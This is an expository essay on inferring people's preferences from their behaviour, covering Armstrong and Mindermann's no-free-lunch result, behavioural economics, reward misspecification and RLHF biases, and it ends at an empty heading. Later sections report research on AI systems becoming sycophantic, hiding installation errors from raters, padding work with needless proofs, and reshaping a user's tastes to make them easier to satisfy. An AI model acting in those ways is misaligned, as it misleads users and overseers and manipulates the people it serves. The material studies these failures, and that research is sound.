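The man with the headache remedies plainly wanted relief, so the assistant could mistake his bias only for a fact about the remedies. When an assistant also has to work out what someone wants, it can mistake a limit for a wish. Suppose a woman leaving for work checks the stove and walks to the front door, then goes back twice to check again, and the stove is off every time. She may keep forgetting what she saw, she may have a great fear of fire, or she may enjoy the reassurance of seeing it off. A photo of the stove on her phone would save her two trips if she is forgetful, but it might not help if she likes to look.

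### Three explanations of the same checking

Let a trip back to the stove cost her 1, and measure everything else against leaving at once. Each time she reaches the door, there is a probability $\theta$ that she has forgotten what she saw. If she has, she thinks there is 1 chance in 10,000 that leaving now would cause a fire, and $L$ is how bad a fire would be for her. $R$ is the value of the reassurance she gets from a look. Counting only the next trip, going back is worth $L/10{,}000 + R - 1$ if she has forgotten and $R - 1$ if she remembers. If she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, she goes back with probability

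$$P(\text{back}) = \frac{\theta}{1+e^{-(L/10{,}000\,+\,R\,-\,1)}} + \frac{1-\theta}{1+e^{-(R-1)}}$$

| Explanation | $\theta$ | $L$ | $R$ | Goes back on an ordinary day | Goes back if she has a photo | Goes back if a fire would be twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor memory | 0.8 | 12,300 | 0 | 50% | 27% | 70% |
| Great fear of fire | 0.4 | 27,100 | 0 | 50% | 27% | 56% |
| Liking for reassurance | 0 | Any | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

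On ordinary days, she looks exactly three times on one day in eight, whichever explanation is right. The probability of every other number of looks is also the same, so watching her for a year of ordinary days would not show which explanation is correct. If she forgot half as often, a loss just over twice as large would lead to the same behavior. Fear alone would not send her back in this model, since she has nothing to fear if she remembers that the stove was off. Overestimating the chance of a fire would have the same effect as a larger loss, because she multiplies the two when deciding whether to look.

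Unusual days are more informative. If she can check a photo at the door, her memory no longer matters, and only the woman who likes reassurance keeps going back half the time. If her dog is at home and a fire would be twice as bad, the forgetful woman goes back noticeably more often. The fearful woman changes less, because she already goes back nearly every time she forgets. But to use these differences, the assistant must make two assumptions about her mind: that the photo replaces only her memory and is not itself reassuring, and that the dog doubles the loss for her.

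### Can any goal explain any behaviour?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour, from any range of situations, would be enough without such assumptions. Their case has four parts:

1. A person's behaviour is the result of applying a planner $p$ to a reward function $R$. The planner is everything that turns wishes into actions, including beliefs, memory failures and carelessness. If $\pi$ is what the person would do in every situation, then $\pi = p(R)$.
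2. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour.
3. So an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation still could not rule out a single reward function.
4. Preferring simple explanations does not lead the observer to the right pair of planner and reward function.

They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that the observer cannot get these from observation alone.

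The proof that any reward function will fit takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. For the woman and her stove, all these accounts fit perfectly:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner simply makes her do what she does.
- She earns a point for whatever she actually does at each moment and nothing for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account she never makes a mistake.
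- She loses a point for whatever she actually does, and she always takes the worst action available.
- She wants her house to burn down, but plans so perversely that she does exactly what a forgetful person who dreaded fire would do.

The last account comes from reversing a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Applying the negative planner to the negative reward function gives

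$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

so the behaviour is the same in every situation. An assistant that accepted this account would turn the stove on for her.

The mathematics is correct, but it allows planners that nobody would find plausible. The division into planner and reward function is easier to doubt. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. But if the woman has no settled reward function, the assistant is no better off, because it would be looking for something that does not exist.

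### Why simplicity does not settle it

One could object that these accounts are contrived and that an observer should prefer a simpler one. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex a planner and reward function are together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both (their Kolmogorov complexity).

Simplicity gives no reliable reason to believe that she dreads fire instead of wanting one. The reversed account adds only two minus signs to the original, and a programmer can often avoid even that extra length by writing "smallest" for "largest" and changing the signs of the rewards. Avoiding it matters because, under the usual preference for simplicity, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten bits would favour the original by about 1,000 to 1.

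The other three accounts are close to the shortest possible. Any program that describes a planner and a reward function can be used to compute the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of the three adds only a few lines to that program. An account that people would accept also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for something, and an accurate account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

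Two parts of this argument are weaker than the rest. First, program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right account is the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs, but they do not derive this sensible requirement from anything more basic. Second, they only conjecture that the right account is more complex, and their evidence is mostly qualitative. For example, cultures disagree about why people act as they do, and centuries of work have failed to find a simple rule for telling mistakes from preferences.

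The conjecture may be wrong. A dread of fire could help explain many things the woman does, from checking the stove to buying smoke alarms, so the shortest program for her behaviour might contain her real wishes and limits. The right account would then be about as short as the contrived ones, but not clearly shorter, so a preference for simplicity would still not select it.

### What an observer can still do

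People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result applies to people too, so people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. For example, a neighbour who saw the woman return to the stove would never consider that she wanted a fire. An assistant therefore needs assumptions of this kind too, but the result doesn't make its task hopeless.

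One candidate is computational rationality, the hypothesis that people do the best they can within their cognitive limits. It rules out the account in which a woman wants a fire but reliably prevents one, since she would not be doing the best she could. It does not distinguish between poor memory, great fear and a liking for reassurance, because in all three cases she is pursuing her own ends as well as she can, apart from some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that researchers could derive a full account of human planning this way. They argue that it would be extremely difficult to explain biases as optimal in the environment in which humans evolved, and that doing so would assume people's goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they consider certainly false.

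Watching someone in different situations helps only once we have made such an assumption. The photo and the dog can separate the explanations in the table because the table contains only three. A sensible account and its reversal predict the same actions in every situation, so no new situation could separate them. Psychologists can measure forgetting independently, but even with a memory test they have to assume that the participants want to give the right answers.

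Another option is to examine how the person's brain reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, is betting confidently, and she stays in. Perhaps she wants to win and is judging by the cards, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and is judging by his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check her code to see which explanation is right. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in when it is below one half. But this works only if the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean, and brains have no such labels.

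### What added assumptions buy

Evans and colleagues show how much an observer can learn after narrowing the range of planners. Their simulated people walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. The observer doesn't know what they like, which places they think are open, how noisy their choices are or how they treat delays, but it assumes they are trying to get what they like.

Some of these people discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward $d$ steps away is worth $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. With $k = 1$ and one-day steps, a person prefers \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow, which is worth only \$55 now. But they prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, because the first is worth \$3.44 now and the second \$3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the \$100. Evans and colleagues call someone who doesn't foresee this change naive, and someone who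 does sophisticated.

Suppose a naive person with $k = 1$ sets out for a vegetarian café 6 steps away, and the route passes a doughnut shop after 4 steps. At the start, the café is worth $C/7$ to them and the doughnuts $D/5$, so they head for the café only if $C$ is more than 1.4 times $D$. One step from the doughnut shop, the café is worth $C/4$ and the doughnuts $D/2$, so they give in only if $C$ is less than twice $D$. An observer who sees them set out for the café and stop for doughnuts can therefore infer that they value the café between 1.4 and 2 times as much as the doughnuts, even though they ended up at the doughnut shop.

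This conclusion depends on the person being naive. Evans and colleagues' model also allows for the possibility that the person chose very noisily. A sophisticated person with similar tastes would take a longer route to avoid the temptation, but someone who hoped to eat at a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed might take the same detour.

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. They told 120 people that a character knew all about the restaurants, and showed them the character's earlier trips to the café. The judges rated temptation the most plausible explanation for the trip that ended in doughnuts and for the detour. In another experiment, 50 people saw a character choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of the judges thought so. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference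 for doughnuts and attributed the café trip to noise.

The agreement between the model and the judges does not strongly support the model. The judges' figure has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so it is consistent with an even split. The model's 59% also depends on how likely the researchers assumed noisy choices to be, and it rises if they assume a lower probability. The stronger finding is that the judges did not simply count the meals, since counting would have favoured doughnuts.

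Because the character was invented and had no real preferences, an experiment of this kind can't show that the model or the judges were right. It can show only that the model reflects the assumptions people make about each other. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority. Until there is one, researchers may build models that reproduce the judges' mistakes as well as their insight.

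### The same difficulty in economics

Economists meet this problem whenever people choose without knowing what will happen. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and many researchers had concluded that they care about fairness. Manski calculates the best offer for two kinds of proposer under three beliefs about the other player. With \$12 to divide, the offers are:

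| What the proposer believes | Wants the most money for themselves | Cares equally about both players' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of acceptance rises from 1/2 for an offer of nothing to certainty for half | \$3 | \$6 |
| The chance rises from zero for an offer of nothing to certainty for half | \$6 | \$6 |
| The chance rises from zero for an offer of nothing to certainty only for the whole sum | \$6 | \$8 |

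Four of the six proposers offer half, and two of those four are selfish. Someone who saw only the offers could not tell whether a proposer was generous or afraid of refusal.

Manski found a similar problem in studies of education. Suppose young people ignore their own ability when they estimate how much a degree would raise their income. A researcher who assumes they take their ability into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about income.

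Manski's remedy is to ask people how probable they think different outcomes are. The assistant could ask the woman at the door whether she is sure the stove is off. In the model above, she would be unsure 80% of the time if she had a poor memory, 40% if she had a great fear of fire, and never if she only liked reassurance. Asking her is the most practical way to separate the three explanations, although it assumes she answers honestly. Because people may not have exact probabilities in mind, Manski also suggests letting them give a range.

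Rawat and Rust count 11 unknown numbers describing a person's rewards, beliefs and patience in a problem with just two states and two actions. An observer has only two choice probabilities from which to recover them. Rawat and Rust also give a reward function that always fits, which sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. This function resembles the account in which the woman earns a point for whatever she does.

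A common solution is to treat the person's beliefs and patience as known, and also to fix the reward for one action in every state. The remaining rewards then follow from the choices. If the fixed values are wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, but the fit will still be perfect, so it won't reveal the error. The stove calculation made a similar assumption when it set the loss from a trip at 1. If the woman's loss from a trip were only 0.5, the loss from fire that fits her behaviour at $\theta = 0.4$ would be about 12,700 instead of 27,100.

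Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching them in two environments that work differently enough. The proof takes as given how the person chooses, so it does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. Rawat and Rust also cite work showing that an observer can sometimes predict how people will respond to a change without knowing their rewards. An assistant may therefore be able to predict how often the woman will go back under a new routine but not know whether it is good for her.

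### Using mistakes to find preferences

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, are more optimistic about what choices can reveal. They start with choices where the person's preferences are obvious, use bets to find out what the person believes, and compare those beliefs with the facts. They then use any mistake they find to interpret choices where the preferences are less obvious.

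Suppose a fair coin has come up heads six times. A correct bet on the next flip wins a dollar with probability 0.55 if the bet was on heads and 0.45 if it was on tails. A woman who prefers a better chance of a dollar and doesn't care how the coin lands should bet on heads. If she bets on tails, she probably believes that tails is due, which is the gambler's fallacy. Now she chooses to receive blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and makes the opposite choice after six tails. She must prefer blueberries, since she attaches them to the result she thinks more likely, but an observer who assumed she was fully rational would miss this preference.

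The assistant could offer the woman at the door a choice between a dollar if the stove is on and a dollar with some known probability. The probability at which she switched from one to the other would show how likely she thought it was that the stove was on. This is less reliable than betting on coins, because the method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not the stove is on, and it would be worth little to her if the stove had set her kitchen on fire.

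Köszegi and Rabin accept that a theory in which the woman makes no mistakes could fit the same bets, because she might enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads. They reject that explanation because such a taste would be odd and would explain nothing else, whereas the gambler's fallacy also explains her choice of berries. That is a good reason, but it is a judgement about what people are like, and Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer has to supply such judgements.

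In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), the same two economists argue that choices would not reveal well-being even if people never made mistakes, because having an option can itself affect how people feel. The woman might go back to the stove whenever she can, because staying at the door would make her anxious, and yet be happiest when she can't go back. Her trips to the stove can't reveal this, because she never chooses whether going back is possible. Even offering her that choice might not help, since she might dislike admitting that she needs to be stopped.

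### Which wishes should count

So far, the woman's memory has not affected her wishes, even if an observer struggled to tell the two apart. A limit can also change what someone wants. Suppose she has burned several stews because she forgot them, and now eats bread and cheese most evenings. If she would make stew again if she had a stove that switched itself off, her tastes have not changed, and the assistant should tell her about such stoves. But she may turn down the new stove because, after years of simple suppers, she no longer wants anything complicated. Her forgetfulness has then led to a new preference, and the assistant has to decide whether to respect it.

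Bernheim and Rangel (2007), in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, propose to judge what is good for people by what they would choose, even when their choices are inconsistent. Under the version they published in 2009, one option is better for a person than a second if the person never chooses the second when both are available. If the woman always takes bread and cheese over stew, whatever stove she has, then bread and cheese is better for her, and it doesn't matter how she came to want it. If she chooses stew in the morning and bread and cheese in the evening, the rule does not rank them. They also let an analyst set aside choices a person made while misunderstanding the options.

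Köszegi and Rabin object to considering only what people choose. They think some planners will want to serve people's values even when people don't act on them. If the woman turns down the new stove only because she wrongly thinks it will let the stew burn, they would still count her wish for stew. They say this doesn't impose anyone else's values on her, because the evidence for the wish comes from her own behaviour. Bernheim replies that trying to infer the well-being behind people's choices raises serious conceptual difficulties.

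The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because Bernheim and Rangel could also set aside her refusal of the stove on the grounds that she misunderstood it. Both therefore need some way to recognize a mistake. They differ more when her choices conflict and nobody can identify a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel then leave the options unranked, which is cautious but gives an assistant little guidance. Köszegi and Rabin would look for a theory that ranks the options, at the risk of choosing the wrong theory. If she understands the stove and has come to like bread and cheese, neither approach gives the assistant a reason to urge her to eat stew.

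Counting a new wish is harder to justify when the assistant helped to create it. Suppose the assistant praises simple suppers until a woman stops asking for anything else. Her behaviour afterwards is consistent with her having acquired a new taste, but also with her keeping the old one while the assistant overrides her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant that assigned even a small probability to the new taste being genuine might expect to do better by changing her. It would do best by giving her a taste that was very easy to satisfy.

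## What happens to learned preferences when the model of the person is wrong

Every user model has errors, and some matter much more than others. A model is misspecified if it leaves out or misdescribes how the person really chooses. In the drinks rooms example, the observer's model was misspecified because it didn't account for the man forgetting the notice, so the observer concluded that he preferred coffee when he preferred tea.

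### Which errors are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows how far a person can depart from a standard user model before the observer draws false conclusions. If the observer assumes the wrong $\beta$, the inferred ranking of outcomes is still correct. The Boltzmann formula also identifies the best action correctly whenever the person takes it most often, however their errors are distributed. The man who opened the wrong door on 70% of mornings does not meet this condition.

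A wrong discount factor can do real harm. Suppose a woman can eat a biscuit now, wait three hours for dinner, or have neither. The biscuit is worth 2 to her, dinner 10 and neither 0. She is impatient, and each hour's delay halves the value of a reward, so dinner is worth only $10 \times 0.5^3 = 1.25$ at the moment she chooses. With $\beta = 1$, she takes the biscuit 62% of the time and waits for dinner 29% of the time. An observer who sees her choose many times can work backwards to the values:

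| What the observer assumes | Inferred value of the biscuit | Inferred value of dinner |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 2 | 10 |
| A $\beta$ twice too large | 1 | 5 |
| A discount factor of 0.9 per hour instead of 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 |

The observer in the last row assumes she is patient, so it concludes that she doesn't care much for dinner. If both were available, it would give her the biscuit instead of dinner. Skalse and Abate find that a wrong account of how the environment works can also be harmful. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

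### When small errors grow and when they don't

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) starts with a similar warning but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. A heating dial that runs from 0 to 1 roughly illustrates its example, which has one unknown preference and one observed action. An observer sees a woman set the dial to 0.9 and concludes that she likes heat. In fact she likes the cold, but a quirk makes her a billion times more likely than the observer thinks to choose a setting in a band one trillionth wide around 0.9. The observer's model describes her almost perfectly, because the quirk affects fewer than one in a thousand of her choices, but the only choice the observer saw was one of them.

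Hong and colleagues prove that, when actions vary continuously, such a person exists for any data set and any standard user model, no matter how closely the model must match the person. They don't expect to find such a person in practice, because the proof places the quirk in exactly the behavior the observer happens to record.

They then add a condition that rules out such quirks. Roughly, as the reward for an option rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. If $w$ is the true reward parameter and $\hat w$ the inferred one, then

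$$\mathbb{E}\,[(\hat w - w)^2] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $D$ measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's (their Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person meets). The constant $c$ is larger when choices respond more sharply to rewards. The bound limits the square of the error in the reward, although Hong and colleagues call it linear. To halve the largest error the bound allows, researchers would have to cut $D$ to a quarter of its value.

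The bound is little help with large errors. If tea is worth 1 more than coffee to the man at the doors and $\beta$ is 1, the standard model predicts that he will choose wrongly on 27% of mornings. He does so on 70%, which makes $D$ about 0.40. If the difference in value can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, then $c$ is at most 0.2, and the bound allows a squared error of 4, the largest possible on this scale.

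Hong and colleagues also bound $D$ for people who misunderstand how their actions work, but this bound is very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the assumed transition probabilities allows a $D$ of 8, twenty times the figure for the man at the doors. The bound shows that the damage disappears as the model of the person becomes perfect, but it doesn't guarantee that the damage is small when the model is merely good.

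Their experiments are more reassuring. They simulated people who overestimated their control, cared too little about the future or were still learning, and small errors in the user model went with small errors in the inferred reward. They also had 10 people play a version of Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate their pooled games. The observer's estimates of where the landing pad was improved as the researchers moved its user model from a near-perfect player towards the imitation of the real ones. However, each step mixed in more of the correct model, whereas real improvements to a user model may correct one bias and leave another untouched.

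### When a mistake reveals a preference

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person's preferences can be easier to learn than a perfectly rational person's, if the observer has the right model of the irrationality.

In the drinks rooms, a man who remembers the notice goes straight to the tea whether he values it 1 point more than coffee or 10 points more, so an observer learns only which drink he prefers. For a man who realizes that he has forgotten the notice, walking back to read it raises the chance of getting tea from 70% to 100%. If the walk loses him 1 point, it is worthwhile only when he values tea at least 3.3 points more than coffee. An observer who knows that he has forgotten therefore learns something about how strongly he prefers tea from whether he walks back. An observer who wrongly assumes that he remembers might conclude that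 he walked back because he likes the lobby.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic similarly whichever reward function they had, so watching them removed less than 1% of the observer's uncertainty. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. Watching these drivers removed half the uncertainty.

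They also tested eight kinds of irrationality in small, randomly generated decision problems. For seven of the eight, at least one strength of the bias made the person more informative than a rational one. Many other strengths made the person less informative, so the results don't show that irrationality usually helps. The advantage also depends on the situation. If the tea room started charging, the man with the perfect memory would soon reveal how much he valued tea.

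A wrong model gave much worse results. When the observer treated a biased person as noisily optimal, it could end up further from the truth than its initial guess. But the model did not have to be exact. In many cases, an observer did better than one using the Boltzmann formula if it knew the kind of bias but not its strength, or if it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

This is encouraging for an assistant that knows a person forgets but has only a rough estimate of how fast. However, the experiments did not test forgetting, and all the people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that they had little choice but to use simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the inferred preferences against it.

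### Learning the bias from data

An observer might try to learn what kind of bias a person has instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to reproduce how a simulated person plans across many similar tasks, and used it to infer what the person wanted.

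Any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, so the method needs further assumptions. It assumes that the person plans the same way in every task. It also assumes either that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks or that the person is close enough to optimal for an optimal planner to be a good starting point.

The assistant can use tasks with known rewards here, as it can when calibrating $\beta$. If a colleague often sent the man for tea and he kept coming back with coffee, the assistant could learn what kind of mistake he makes and interpret his other choices accordingly. This works only if he is just as forgetful when getting a drink for himself.

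According to Chan and colleagues, Shah and colleagues' method had very little advantage over assuming a Boltzmann-rational person. Shah and colleagues blamed this on their neural network being a less reliable planner than an exact calculation. Hong and colleagues summarize the work as concluding that it is difficult to learn biases without prior knowledge. Two methods from 2026 are less ambitious. They try to identify unreliable evidence, then either give it less weight or request more evidence.

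### Giving suspect evidence less weight

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on raters' comparisons of answers. One of its examples is a puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because everyone in the first group is also in the second.

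Their method gives each comparison its own $\beta$. Another language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D_i$ that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(h-D_i)}}$$

where $h$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta_i$ falls to one half, and $k$ sets how abruptly it falls.

Suppose three raters choose the biased answer for every one who chooses the correct answer. The learned reward will favour the correct answer only if that one rater's $\beta_i$ is more than three times as large as each of the others'. With $k = 10$ and $h = 0.5$, a confident judge that sets $D_i$ to 0.9 for the biased choice and 0.1 for the correct one makes that rater's $\beta_i$ 55 times as large. A less confident judge that sets $D_i$ to 0.6 and 0.4 makes it only 2.7 times as large, so the learned reward still favours the biased answer.

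Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. They simulated the raters by mixing biased and correct labels in fixed proportions. Before training, their main language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct after training with $\beta = 1$ | Correct after training with varying $\beta$ |
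|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Neither other fixed values of $\beta$ nor random ones did better than 1, just as varying $\beta$ from day to day could not correct the mistake about the man's taste for tea. A $\beta$ that depends on the chosen answer can outweigh a majority for the wrong answer, but it no longer describes how a person chooses, since the two answers' probabilities don't add up to 1. It is a measure, set by the judge, of how far to trust the rater.

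The method is therefore limited by how well the judge recognizes each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with training at $\beta = 1$. For four kinds where its accuracy was near chance, they rose by at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to misidentify the biased answer.

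The questions had correct answers, so there was an agreed standard for calling a choice biased, but preferences often have no such standard. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic, and they defend it only where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally. That defence is strong for the Linda puzzle but would be much weaker for a rater who simply likes short answers.

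### Asking about what a demonstration left out

Sometimes the observer can ask the person for better evidence. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves it past a laptop at varying distances. The distances may vary because the person doesn't care about the laptop, or because they care but had too much else to think about.

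Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own rationality parameter, so the probability of a movement $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, $w_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they give it. Only the product $\beta_i w_i$ affects behaviour, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not show whether the person cares little about the laptop or gives it little attention.

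The robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that take this distance into account. When it combines the two sets of demonstrations, it gives the neglected feature a low $\beta_i$ in the original set and a high one in the new set.

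In simulations, this method usually recovered the person's preferences faster than asking about random features. Twelve people then tried it with a real robot arm. After an explanation that named the neglected feature, their demonstrations improved the robot's performance by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. Performance fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explaining why, and by 0.016 when it showed them what it had learned so far.

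These differences are small, and the study made the robot's task easier. The explanation always named the right feature, and the researchers had told participants to care about all four. Outside the laboratory, the robot's question might create a preference, since a person who had never thought about the laptop might start avoiding it just because the robot mentioned it.

### People who are still learning

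A person's errors may also fade as they gain experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what an observer can learn from someone who improves over time when it sees their actions but not their rewards. The answer depends on which of two assumptions the observer makes.

The weaker assumption is that the person is a no-regret learner, which means that their average loss per step, compared with the best behaviour, eventually shrinks to zero. The observer can then learn what is best for them by assuming that their favourite action is whatever they did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one situation, an observer who follows this guess loses at most 1 more in total than the person loses while learning. With several situations, the observer makes this guess separately for each, and the extra loss is at most the number of situations.

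But the observer can't learn how much the person likes anything else. Someone who watches only thrillers from the first evening may hate every other kind of film or may like all kinds equally. In either case the person is a no-regret learner and behaves identically. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can guarantee that its average error about the full set of preferences will shrink. An assistant could recommend another thriller, but would have no basis for choosing another kind of film if there were no thrillers left.

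The stronger assumption is that the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates that approach the true values. The observer can then count all the person's choices so far and apply the formula in reverse. Suppose one café is worth 1 more than another to a woman whose $\beta$ is 1. She chooses at random for 20 days and then knows which she prefers. On average, the observer would estimate the difference at about 0.47 after 40 days, 0.89 after 200 and 0.98 after 1,000. Her early choices matter less as later ones accumulate, so the observer doesn't need to know when she stopped learning.

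Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person learns at a typical rate, the observer's average error after $T$ choices shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The guarantee requires the observer to know $\beta$, and it weakens when the person rarely chooses some of the options. For this kind of learner, they only conjecture that similar guarantees hold for finding the best action or matching the person's choice probabilities.

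Neither assumption holds for someone who forgets at a steady rate. The man who forgets the notice on half the mornings will miss his tea just as often after years in the job, so his average loss never shrinks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they would like to extend their results to people with limited rationality, and that the Boltzmann formula doesn't account for such limits.

### Raters who favour agreement

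When developers train a language model on people's ratings, the training can magnify a bias in the ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study this for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. In the standard account of this training, the probability of an answer $y$ after training is

$$\pi_\lambda(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

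where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $r$ is the reward learned from the raters, and $\lambda$ is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement becomes more common exactly when it goes together with a high value of $e^{\lambda r}$ among the answers the model would already have given.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into near-certain agreement with a false belief. Suppose that 62% of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees with the belief to one that corrects it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing answer then has a reward about 0.5 higher. If all agreeing answers share one reward and all corrections share another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5\lambda}$. A model that agreed 40% of the time before training would agree 52% of the time at $\lambda = 1$, 83% at $\lambda = 4$ and 99%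 at $\lambda = 10$.

The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that agreed 1% of the time would agree only 7% of the time at $\lambda = 4$. Real rewards vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, and a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make agreement more common even if corrections have the higher average reward. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They derive the smallest penalty for agreement that would keep training from increasing sycophancy.

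### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also be fair but badly informed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when raters see only part of an AI system's work but developers treat the ratings as if the raters had seen all of it. Training on these ratings can reward the system for making its work look better than it is, or for spending too much effort on showing that the work is good.

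Suppose an AI system installs software, and the rater sees only a log. A successful installation is worth 1, and a failed one 0. If the log shows no error, the rater thinks the installation succeeded with probability $p$. The system can behave in three ways:

| Behaviour | True average value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Works carefully and lets errors show; succeeds 80% of the time | 0.8 | $0.8p$ |
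| Works carelessly and hides errors; succeeds 60% of the time | 0.6 | $p$ |
| Works carefully and adds a long proof of the result, which costs the user 0.1 to read | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The rater will never give the best behaviour the highest rating. If $p$ is above 0.7, hiding errors scores highest, and if it is below 0.7, the long proof does. Making the rater more suspicious only replaces hidden errors with long proofs. Lang and colleagues prove a general version, in which a system that has learned anything worse than the best behaviour must have at least one of these two problems. Developers can do better if they know what the raters saw and what they believed as a result, but even then the ratings sometimes don't determine the reward function.

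Forgetting can put a rater in the same position. Someone who has read all of a long conversation but forgotten how it began is rating only the part they remember.

Later work has also considered the reverse case, in which the learning system lacks information. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, point out that a system sees a user's words and clicks but not their beliefs or goals. It has to estimate these hidden states with a model that is itself slightly wrong, and the errors carry over into the reward. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the errors in its beliefs stay bounded over time if

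$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

$\kappa_P$ measures how much the possible futures of any two hidden states overlap, and $\kappa_\Phi$ measures the overlap in what the system would observe in each. Both lie between 0 and 1. The expected error is then at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the error the model adds at each step.

The condition requires the hidden state to change so that its past soon becomes irrelevant. A lost phone stays where it is, so $\kappa_P$ is zero, $\alpha$ is at least 1 and the guarantee doesn't apply. The same is true of a user's lasting beliefs and tastes, which are often what an assistant most needs to know. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system might still track these unchanging states well.

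### Do language models expect people to be rational?

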